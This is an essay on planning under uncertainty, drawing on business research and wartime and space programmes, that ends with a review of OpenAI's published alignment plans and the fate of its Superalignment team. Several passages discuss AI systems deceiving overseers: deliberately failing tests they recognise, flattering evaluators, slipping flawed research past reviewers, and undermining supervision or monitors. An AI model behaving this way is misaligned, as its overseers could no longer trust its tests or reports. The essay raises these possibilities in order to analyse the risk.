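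A study of the oil industry suggests why planning might survive in such conditions. Oil companies had been among the most ambitious corporate planners before the price shocks of the 1970s invalidated their forecasts. In a 2003 study, Robert Grant examined the planning systems of eight of the world's largest oil companies. All eight still planned, but their plans now covered shorter periods and contained fewer detailed instructions and more performance targets. Head offices had cut their planning staffs and relied less on forecasts. Managers of individual businesses devised the strategies and defended them in discussions with head office, which set the general direction and held the managers to their performance targets.

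Grant called this "planned emergence", which is close to what Mintzberg and Waters call an umbrella strategy. Grant found that the systems helped the companies adapt and respond but produced little innovation, roughly as Mintzberg's third charge would predict. The eight companies he studied were very large and rich, with a lot of money at stake and painful experience of failed forecasts, and they chose to loosen their plans rather than abandon them. These case studies can't show that this kind of planning caused the companies' success.

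### Teaching founders to test a theory

The best causal evidence comes from randomised trials with start-up founders. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues published the first in 2020, with 116 Italian start-ups. Every founder received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers taught a randomly chosen half to do this as a scientist would, by stating a theory of why their idea should work, deriving hypotheses from it, and testing them against thresholds chosen in advance. The other founders learned about the same business tools but used their own judgment about how to apply them.

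A founder who wants to sell meal kits to night-shift nurses might have a theory that nurses eat badly at work because the canteen is closed, and that they would pay to eat better. If the theory is right, most nurses at hospitals with closed canteens should complain about food without prompting, and at least one in ten should put down a deposit. A founder without the theory might ask thirty nurses whether they like the idea, hear that they do, and carry on.

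Over about a year, the founders who had learned the scientific approach performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out early. The researchers then pooled this trial with three more, two in Italy and one in London, covering 759 firms in total. In the larger sample, the training did make founders more likely to abandon their idea altogether, and also more likely to change direction a few times rather than never or many times.

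A founder who abandons a bad idea saves money and years of work. The pattern of changes also suggests that a theory protects founders from two mistakes, ignoring their results and reacting to noise. The first may explain why some founders never change direction, and the second why others change constantly.

Both groups in the trials received structured training, so the trials don't compare planning with no planning. Most of the firms were also very young, and their founders had chosen to apply for training. But the trials do separate planning deliberately from sticking to a plan, which the Ansoff and Mintzberg debate tends to conflate. The trained founders committed in advance to a theory and a test in order to find out whether they should change course.

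### What carries over to alignment research

All of this research concerns plans that organisations used internally, so it bears on whether alignment researchers should write a plan but gives no evidence about whether they should publish it.

Public bodies also lack a profit figure and appear to benefit from planning, so this lack matters less than it first seems. But they can at least count patients treated or roads repaired. Planning does best on effectiveness, the measure that would most easily mislead an AI developer. A developer that completed every item on a mistaken roadmap would score very well on effectiveness and could still train a misaligned model.

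The small number of developers is a bigger problem. A researcher would need a sample of about 150 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.229. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so nobody will ever learn from their records whether the ones that planned more did better at alignment. We could also infer little about any one company from a correlation of this size.

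An average also counts a bankruptcy as one bad result among hundreds, so it is no guide to a failure that might leave nobody alive to learn from it. The possibility of such a failure strengthens Ansoff's case for planning, because ruling out a bad option in advance is worth much more when trying it could be fatal. But that possibility doesn't make anybody better at forecasting, and a team can only rule out the dangers it has thought of.

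Brews and Hunt also found that it takes four years to become good at formal planning. If AI systems speed up research as soon as Anthropic thinks plausible, a developer that took up formal planning late in 2026 might well become good at it too late.

The reasons planning helps apply to alignment research better than the size of the effect does. Alignment researchers need clear roles as much as bus company managers do, and they have to share computing power and agree on who will test which model. *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of 33 samples with 1,885 teams, finds a correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, which corresponds to about 10 per cent of the variation in performance. These teams are closer in size to a research group than an oil company is, but the original studies generally had low statistical power.

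The method Camuffo and colleagues taught would be the easiest for a research team to adopt, because it needs neither a long forecast nor a profit figure. The hypothetical team's monitor, for example, relies on the theory that a model cannot carry out a complicated deception without writing out its reasoning. If that is true, a model that has to answer immediately should fail at deceptive tasks of similar difficulty. The team can decide what success rate would make it stop relying on the monitor before it runs the test.

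The result would still be less trustworthy than a founder's. Nurses may politely say they love the meal kits, but the founder finds out the truth when they don't pay. If a model recognises the test and fails on purpose, the team gets the answer it was hoping for and may have no comparable way to find out that the answer is wrong.

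## Planning research when the problems are not yet known

The founder who wants to sell meal kits to nurses can decide today how to respond to each possible result of her test. An alignment team can prepare in the same way for problems it has thought of, but not for problems nobody has noticed.

*On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) describes this difficulty with a simple model. A project begins in some state of the world, ω, which covers everything that could affect the outcome, such as costs, rivals' intentions and how hard the technology turns out to be. The team chooses a set of actions, A. The starting state and the actions together produce a new state, M(ω, A), where M is the way the world really works. The payoff, Π(M(ω, A), A), depends on the new state and the actions. A team that knew ω and M, and could do the arithmetic,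 would pick the A with the highest payoff.

Real teams have only a list of events they think possible and some beliefs about what causes what. Pich and colleagues call this information adequate if the list separates any two states that would give different payoffs for the same actions, and the team's causal beliefs never rule out something that can happen. A team with adequate information may still be very uncertain. For example, it may know that a supplier will deliver in March or June, and have worked out what to do in each case, without knowing which month it will be.

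Information can be inadequate because the team is unaware of something that matters. Pich and colleagues call this ambiguity, and engineers call it "unknown unknowns". Information can also be inadequate because of complexity, since the team may know all the parts of the problem but be unable to work out how so many of them will interact.

### Instructions, learning and selection

A team with adequate information can decide its actions beforehand and carry them out. Pich and colleagues call this instructionism. The instructions can be a fixed schedule, a schedule with some slack, or a set of rules such as "if this happens, do that". One of their examples is Ladera Ranch, a development in Southern California where a construction team moved earth to make level plots for houses. The team didn't know how wet the soil would be at each spot, and wet soil needs more digging and takes longer to settle.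 There were too many combinations to write a plan for each, so the managers met every week and adjusted. Pich and colleagues still count this as instructionism because the managers could in principle have worked out every response in advance.

When the Ladera Ranch team dug up prehistoric ruins or came across a rare species, adjusting the digging schedule was not enough. The managers had to recognise that their model of the project was wrong, build a new one and plan again. Pich and colleagues call this method learning. It starts when a team sees something its model did not allow for. The team cannot calculate the value of learning beforehand, because it has no probability for an event it has never thought of.

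In selectionism, a team pursues several candidate solutions and keeps the best one after seeing the results. The team doesn't need to understand why that candidate did best, but it must be able to tell which one did.

When each approach is expensive and nobody is in a hurry, Pich and colleagues suggest following one approach and learning along the way. When learning is slow or difficult and the need is urgent, they suggest several independent attempts. Often a team will do best to try a few approaches and learn along the way in each. Pich and colleagues admit that nobody knows the precise rules for choosing.

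They also say how a team should plan under each method. Under learning, managers plan only the next few tasks in detail. For later work, they write down a general logic based on hypotheses. They judge staff partly on problem solving, since the original targets may become obsolete. Under selectionism, managers set a standard that the winner must meet and share the reward with the losing teams, because nobody could have known at the start which team had the right idea. An alignment team that expects surprises could still put all of this in a document.

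Pich and colleagues cite biology as evidence that their list of methods is complete. Some species follow fixed genetic rules, some can learn, and some produce many varied offspring of which a few survive. Bacteria can use the last strategy because their populations survive the loss of most offspring, but an AI developer must never lose control of a very capable model.

The best available test of these ideas on real organisations is a study of 58 start-ups in Shanghai, *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009). Ordinary risk planning was sufficient where both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were low. Trial-and-error learning had the highest potential where unforeseeable uncertainty was high. Where both were high, parallel trials did better, provided that the firm could delay choosing a winner until it saw how each trial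 performed in the market. With 58 firms spread across several combinations of conditions, each comparison rests on few cases, and the successful firms may have differed in other ways. Still, the results agree with the model's predictions.

Alignment research seems to face the same high complexity and high unforeseeable uncertainty as some of the firms. It is also urgent, which favours trying approaches in parallel. The proviso is harder to meet, because an alignment team may have to choose among methods before it has evidence as good as a start-up's sales.

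### What parallel approaches buy

Paying several teams to solve the same problem is often worth the money. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, explained why in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that the case for doing this is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

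*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and criticises a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and there is a 40% chance that tests show the design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to develop, and any other design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good one if there is one. The last column of the table adds Nelson's price for delay, $1 million for every month the project takes.

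| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

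Building two prototypes costs less on average than building one, even if delay costs nothing. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of being stuck with a bad design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. If delay does cost money, it is best to build three.

The bottom row is Scherer's objection that Nelson had not considered building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first was bad. This is the cheapest option for a buyer who doesn't mind waiting. In Scherer's own models, running more attempts at once is better when success is worth more per year and when each attempt is less likely to succeed, while running them one after another is better when each team can learn from the previous attempt. A mixture can be better than either. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance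 that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule over six periods is to start 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works.

The simplest version of the calculation for alignment ignores cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer has five methods for making a very capable model safe, and each has a 20% chance of working. If the methods are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

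Now suppose that all five methods rely on one assumption, for example that models behave in tests as they do in real use, and that all five fail if it is false. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that it is false. If each method still has a 20% chance of working overall, its chance when the assumption is true must be 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. The chance that at least one works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.714⁵), or about 57%. Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption would raise this a little, but never above 70%.

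| Number of methods | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% |
| 3 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 89% | 68% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% |

Suppose a research head has money for a sixth method. Adding another with a 20% chance of success that relies on the same assumption would raise the overall chance of success from 57.0% to 60.7%. Adding one with only a 10% chance that doesn't depend on the assumption or on the other methods would raise it slightly more, to 61.3%.

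This is an argument for funding some unfashionable work and for writing down assumptions. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a team can list the assumptions behind each of its methods and look for any that recur. Researchers who each choose the most promising project they can see, as they might under a purely emergent strategy, have no particular reason to do this and may all end up relying on the same assumption.

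The calculation also assumes that the developer will recognise a method that works. Suppose the five methods are independent again, but each one that doesn't work has a 10% chance of passing the developer's tests anyway. If the developer picks at random among the methods that pass, it has a 58% chance of choosing one that works and a 23% chance of choosing one that doesn't. With a single method, the chances are 20% and 8%. Trying five methods therefore nearly triples both the chance of success and the chance of relying on a method that doesn't work, so part of any budget for parallel approaches should go to better tests.

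### The Manhattan Project

In a 2026 online argument about alignment, one participant offered odds of 10 to 1 that programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project and Apollo had an early roadmap. The participant used "roadmap" to mean a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, rather than dated goals.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, did have one. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the scientists divided the work into two problems. They had to produce enough uranium 235 or plutonium, the materials that could sustain a chain reaction, and design a bomb that would bring the material together fast enough to explode. In May 1942 the authorities were supporting five ways of making the material, each expected to cost about $100 million. At a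 seminar in Berkeley that July, Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues discussed several bomb designs. These included a gun design, in which conventional explosives fire one piece of the material into another, and an implosion design, in which the explosives crush a core of it from all sides.

The seminar also led to a tentative construction programme, but Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, soon saw that its target dates were "wholly unrealistic". That October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pounds. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He had the factories designed and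 built anyway, while the basic research was still going on.

He and his advisers also kept several methods going. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, had warned that dropping some early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". At the Los Alamos laboratory, which Oppenheimer directed, most of the effort went to a gun-type plutonium bomb. Oppenheimer put a small group on implosion as a backup and an even smaller one on a fusion bomb, which he didn't expect to be ready during the war.

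In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so the chain reaction would start before the two pieces in the gun could meet, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that a plutonium gun would never work, which left the project without a bomb design for plutonium. The gun design could still use enriched uranium, but none of the enrichment methods was producing material of the necessary quality.

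Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He stopped work on the plutonium gun but, in case the new measurements were wrong, arranged that his staff could resume it at any time in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. For uranium, he suggested using thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded at the start and the physicist Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its product as raw material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By the spring of 1945, three methods that had once looked like alternatives were working as successive stages of one process. The implosion bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico that July.

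Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel approaches can combine them, add new ones and move people between them, as well as pick a winner. He also presents the case as a lesson in handling unforeseeable uncertainty, which is only partly right. The scientists had identified spontaneous fission early as a danger to the gun design and were trying to measure it. In Pich and colleagues' terms, it was a foreseen event, and implosion was the prepared response. Using thermal diffusion as a first stage of enrichment is a better example of learning, because the original plan treated the enrichment methods as competitors.

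The case also shows that a backup can be weaker than it looks when it shares an assumption with the main plan. Plutonium was a backup in case uranium proved too hard to enrich, but until 1944 the plans for both materials relied mainly on the gun design. The small implosion group was the only serious protection if that design failed for plutonium.

The participant in the online argument would have been right about the Manhattan Project. The early list of problems was correct and included most of the eventual solutions, although the dates and quantities were guesses. Lenfle and Loch point out in *Lost Roots* that the project nevertheless broke the rules of modern project management, which require managers to define the system clearly at the outset and then proceed in orderly phases. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for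 management* (2020), they say that experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear the real story.

An AI developer could not copy all of Groves's approach. He had the full support of the president, nearly unlimited money, and a rule that time mattered more than cost. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, concede that the same methods may not repeat some successes of the 1940s and 1950s, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy.

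### Apollo

In May 1961, when the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, President Kennedy set Apollo's goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The goal and the deadline never changed, but when Kennedy set them, NASA did not know how it would make the trip.

NASA had three main options. A single huge rocket could fly straight to the Moon and land. Smaller rockets could carry up the parts of a spacecraft for assembly in Earth orbit. Or the crew could fly to lunar orbit and send a small lander down to the surface, which would save a lot of weight but would require two spacecraft to meet about 240,000 miles from Earth. Many engineers thought the third option too dangerous. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, campaigned for it, and NASA chose it in July 1962.

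By then NASA had already commissioned the guidance system and the main spacecraft. The early version of that spacecraft could not dock with a lander, because nobody had known there would be one. NASA accepted that starting early would mean some redesign. Pich and colleagues cite the lunar module as a case of selectionism. For its descent engine, NASA had two companies develop rival designs and chose between them in 1965.

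NASA changed other parts of the plan later. Engineers had planned to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in 1963, decided to fly all the stages together on the first launch, and that launch succeeded in November 1967. By that year NASA also had a sequence of seven kinds of mission, lettered A to G, each testing something the next one needed. When the lander fell behind schedule in 1968, managers added a flight that was not in the sequence, sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without a lander, and they later skipped one of the planned steps. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

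A written sequence probably made such changes safer, because managers could see which tests they were skipping and ask whether another flight would cover them. But a plan like this protects people only against the dangers it includes. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket was unfueled. The cabin, however, was full of pure oxygen under pressure, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly. Engineers knew that oxygen feeds fires, but no one had applied that knowledge to this test.

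Apollo therefore also had an early roadmap, in the bet's sense of the term. The roadmap listed the main problems and several possible solutions, and left the central design decision open for more than a year.

### Polaris and the uses of a planning method

The US Navy's Polaris programme set out to build a missile that a submerged submarine could launch at targets more than a thousand miles away. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, dates the work from 1955 to 1960, under a Special Projects Office led by Admiral William Raborn. The Navy settled the mission early but changed the missile's design during the work. It began by working with the Army on a large liquid-fuelled missile, which would have been dangerous aboard a submarine. In 1956, after weapons scientists forecast a much lighter warhead, it switched to a smaller missile with solid fuel. After the Soviet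 Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Navy brought the schedule forward by several years and accepted a shorter range for the first version.

The programme became famous for its planning method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Planners first listed every task and which tasks had to come before it. Engineers then gave an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for each task. The planners weighted the likely figure four times as heavily as each of the others, so a task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks had an expected duration of (4 + 4 × 6 + 14) ÷ 6, or 7 weeks. A computer then found the longest chain of dependent tasks, where any delay would hold up the whole programme. PERT allows for tasks that take longer than expected, but not for tasks that nobody has listed. Pich and colleagues class it as instructionism.

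Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the management scholar Peter Morris, who wrote that PERT and a similar technique gave rise to systems that became almost synonymous with project management over the next 20 years. They ask what evidence there was that PERT worked, a question the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky had studied in detail. His book *The Polaris System Development* (1972) presents PERT as largely a device for protecting the programme from outside interference. In a separate account, he writes that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, and that the Special Projects Office cultivated the myth that it did. Other organisations then copied PERT, which he counts among "near useless management technologies".

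The plan may still have helped indirectly. If a reputation for modern management kept Congress and rival offices from interfering, the engineers may have been freer to change the missile when they needed to. In that case the plan was useful, but not for its stated purpose. This makes it hard to judge an AI developer by its published plan. A detailed and impressive document may direct the research, or it may mainly reassure regulators and journalists while the researchers do something else. Outsiders who admired the charts in 1960 had little means of telling the difference, and the missile's success seemed to confirm that the charts worked.

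### The semiconductor industry's roadmap

The closest precedent for competing companies publishing a shared technical plan is the semiconductor industry's roadmap. American chipmakers produced the first edition in 1992. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and experts from across the industry revised it regularly until the last edition, dated 2015.

The fixed part was the trend Gordon Moore had observed in 1965, that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The industry planned on the assumption that this would continue. The roadmap covered about 15 years, and its tables gave the feature sizes, materials and tolerances that each year would require if the trend held. Later editions coloured each cell to show whether manufacturers had a working solution, knew of one, or knew of none. People in the industry called the mass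 of red cells in the later years, where no solution was known, "the red brick wall".

The red cells showed everyone, including universities and the makers of specialised equipment, which problems were still open and when the industry would need an answer. The roadmap generally listed several candidate solutions without choosing among them. Around 2000, the candidates for printing ever finer patterns included extreme ultraviolet light, X-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

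Some of its expectations were badly wrong. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but chips running that fast would have become too hot, so ordinary processors stayed at around 3 or 4. The industry had also expected to print its next generation of chips with 157-nanometre light. Within a few years it dropped that plan and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which let it keep using 193-nanometre light. The next edition included the new method. Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet light in mass production only at the end of the 2010s, more than a decade later than its supporters had first hoped.

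The chips kept improving, but it is hard to say how much of this the roadmap caused, because no comparable industry went without one. It surely helped suppliers have their machines ready at about the same time as the chipmakers. It also gave each company a schedule to beat, and for part of the 1990s the industry moved faster than its own projections. By the time the companies gave up the roadmap, only a few of them could still afford to make the most advanced chips, and firms had less to gain from a common timetable.

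Alignment researchers could borrow the red cells without the rest. They could list the safeguards that models of a given capability will need in a table, and colour each one by whether anybody knows how to build it. The table would show outsiders where the gaps are without requiring a developer to pretend that it had solutions.

### Targets that people could measure

All four programmes had an early roadmap in the loose sense of the bet, and all four roadmaps were wrong about important details. These cases are weak evidence that the roadmaps caused the success, because people remember these programmes for having succeeded. The United States also spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The programme had a clear goal and two companies working on rival engines, but it had not produced a usable aircraft when Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

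These programmes also had a target that people could check, such as whether the bomb exploded or the astronauts came back. A chipmaker could measure a transistor under a microscope. When a plan was wrong, the people carrying it out found out, often quickly. Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun because of a measurement that his physicists could repeat with the same result.

Parts of alignment have targets like this. Anthropic could set a target date for its jailbreak-finding system because it could compare the system's results with the best human submissions. But nobody can yet measure whether a model will still do what people intend once they can no longer check its work. A developer that sets a target date for this has to choose a substitute it can measure.

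## Publishing a research plan: OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team assigned to the problem. The company had published an earlier plan in 2022 and has published several statements since, so anyone can compare them to see what it kept and dropped.

### An AI that does alignment research

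In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that they expected it to be very hard to find a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They proposed a more limited plan, in which OpenAI would build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, align it well enough to rely on it, and use it to solve the remaining problems.

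The first step was training from human feedback, which OpenAI already used in its products. Training a model this way took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used in GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. By selling the model, OpenAI also learned things its tests had missed, for instance that some customers found the new answers less creative. But the method works only while people can judge the answers. OpenAI expected models to take on work that people could not easily check, such as finding every flaw in a large program, and worried that a model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear.

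The second step was therefore to train models to help with the judging. Suppose a model has summarised a 300-page report that the evaluator has no time to read. A second model can list possible mistakes in the summary, with page numbers, and the evaluator can check those pages. In one of OpenAI's experiments, people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a model gave them critical comments. The comments also helped with summaries that the researchers had asked people to make wrong but plausible.

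The third step was to hand alignment research over to AI systems, with people spending less of their time producing ideas and more of it reviewing the systems' ideas. OpenAI believed that reviewing alignment research is much easier than doing it, and most of the plan depends on this. It also thought these systems could be fairly narrow, with no goals of their own and no unrestricted access to the internet, which should make them easier to align than general ones.

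OpenAI named no deadline, budget or condition under which it would stop, but it listed ways the plan could fail. OpenAI said it was putting too little into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness (making models behave well in unusual conditions). Lessons from current models might not carry over if the technology changed abruptly. And the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

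### Praise from people who rejected the method

In December 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, though they disagreed with the plan itself, which they summed up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with alternative branches for the uncertain parts and with sensitive details left vague. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most intellectual work.)

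They did not expect everything to go as planned, but they wanted a plan because it makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has undermined one. They also hoped companies would compete to have the sanest plan.

Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, public or secret. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies had different plans, or pieces of plans, and had never agreed on one. Bensinger had not shown either company a draft and warned that these impressions might be wrong. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, thought he should have checked with the companies first. Bensinger replied that people who know the field should be able to discuss AI companies' mistakes without that added friction.

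When someone asked what MIRI's own plan for solving alignment was, Bensinger said it didn't have one. MIRI had put all its effort into a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020 and concluded that they were progressing too slowly. It now helped fund any idea that offered even a little hope, while its researchers followed their own interests. In effect, MIRI was waiting for a strategy to emerge. Bensinger thought this was acceptable because MIRI was not trying to build AGI, but he thought a company that was trying to build it needed a plan.

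### What the critics found

Yudkowsky and Soares invited readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan, and several did over the next two months. Leike thanked them and asked for more.

The researcher John Wentworth replied with links to essays he had already written. One compares using AI to align AI to releasing Godzilla to fight a bigger monster. His point is that people can rely on the helper's research only if they have already aligned the helper. Leike answered in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that OpenAI only had to align a system capable enough to make more progress than people could, and was not trying to solve every alignment problem. He also thought recent developments had made AI look easier to align than before, and he repeated that evaluation is easier than generation.

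That answer works well for honest mistakes. If a system proposes a proof with a gap, a reviewer who could never have found the proof may still find the gap. It works less well for a system that tries to get a bad method past its reviewers, because it would choose the flaws they were least likely to notice.

Another critic, in a long comment on the challenge, argued that Leike's approach of learning from each model in turn by trial and error was too dangerous. The critic wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a system that would force it to change course if the predictions failed. The critic also asked whether OpenAI had a procedure that would let it hold back work on its next model until it had aligned the current one, since it had not described any.

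A third objection was that an AI system able to do alignment research could also do other AI research. Leike had accepted in March 2022 that such a system might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because the two kinds of work are so similar in practice. He answered that companies would probably be automating AI research by then anyway. If so, OpenAI's plan adds little danger, but its alignment researchers would still have to keep up with everyone else's automated research, and OpenAI gave no reason to think they would.

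The same commenter complained that the plan was "just a meta-plan", since it came down to building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again. This is a bit harsh, since a team that expects surprises can only outline its later work. But Pich and colleagues want such an outline to rest on hypotheses, and the commenter was right that OpenAI had not said what would count against its plan.

OpenAI's next plan addressed some of these criticisms. It added an automated search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model, and it proposed testing the methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. It also named two assumptions that might fail, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. The critics may have prompted some of these changes, but OpenAI had already admitted neglecting robustness and interpretability,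 and it did not explain why it made the changes. The new plan did not include a procedure for changing course, which was the commenter's main request, and it kept the idea that Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth most disliked.

### Four years and 20 per cent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan says Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and related methods. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

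The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. It would then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to scale up that researcher's work and align more capable systems step by step. The announcement was much more specific than the 2022 plan. OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence by July 2027, and pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years."

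In place of a direct measurement, OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community. This is a demanding standard that OpenAI could not meet by grading itself. If the team failed, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least let everyone "plan appropriately", but it did not say it would stop building more capable models.

The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

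### What happened to the computing power

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI had never given it close to 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share in the quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, but another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

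In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a *New Yorker* article, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

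Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources listed several readings, and some press coverage suggested another. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out the words "to date", so a reader could think the pledge also covered computing power OpenAI had yet to buy. The table shows how much the readings differ, with OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 set at 100 units. The figures in the last row are based on an illustrative assumption that OpenAI's total doubles every year.

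| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Almost all of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

On the third reading, a team that got 1 or 2 per cent in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach before 2027. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so it did not offer him this defence. It would have been awkward anyway, because the company had disbanded the team that was supposed to get the other 17 units.

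Even so, publishing the figure mattered. Every research team wants more computing power, so without the figure Leike's complaint would have sounded like an ordinary budget dispute. Because the figure was public, journalists could ask whether OpenAI had kept a specific promise, and people who had worked there could answer. But outsiders could not have discovered the shortfall from the figure alone, because they could not see the budget. The people who told Kahn about the shortfall would speak only anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares in the company.

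Publishing the figure didn't get the team its computers either. If the pledge was made public to pressure OpenAI into keeping it, that failed, because the embarrassment came only after the team was gone. The pledge may have worked better as advertising. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in May 2024. They thanked him and described an approach based on a "very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and careful thought at each step. They did not mention the 20 per cent or the four-year deadline. Kahn reads the reply as a shift from working out how to make future models safe to testing models under development. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's members into its wider research organisation rather than keep them separate, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s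 Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

A reasonable case for that change is that researchers who sit with the people building a model can see problems early, while a separate team can produce papers that nobody uses. But in 2023 OpenAI had said that its existing techniques would not work on superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise it, and testing current models more carefully does not remove that problem. OpenAI could have argued that the problem had turned out to be smaller than it feared, or that a separate team was the wrong way to tackle it, and readers could then have judged the argument.

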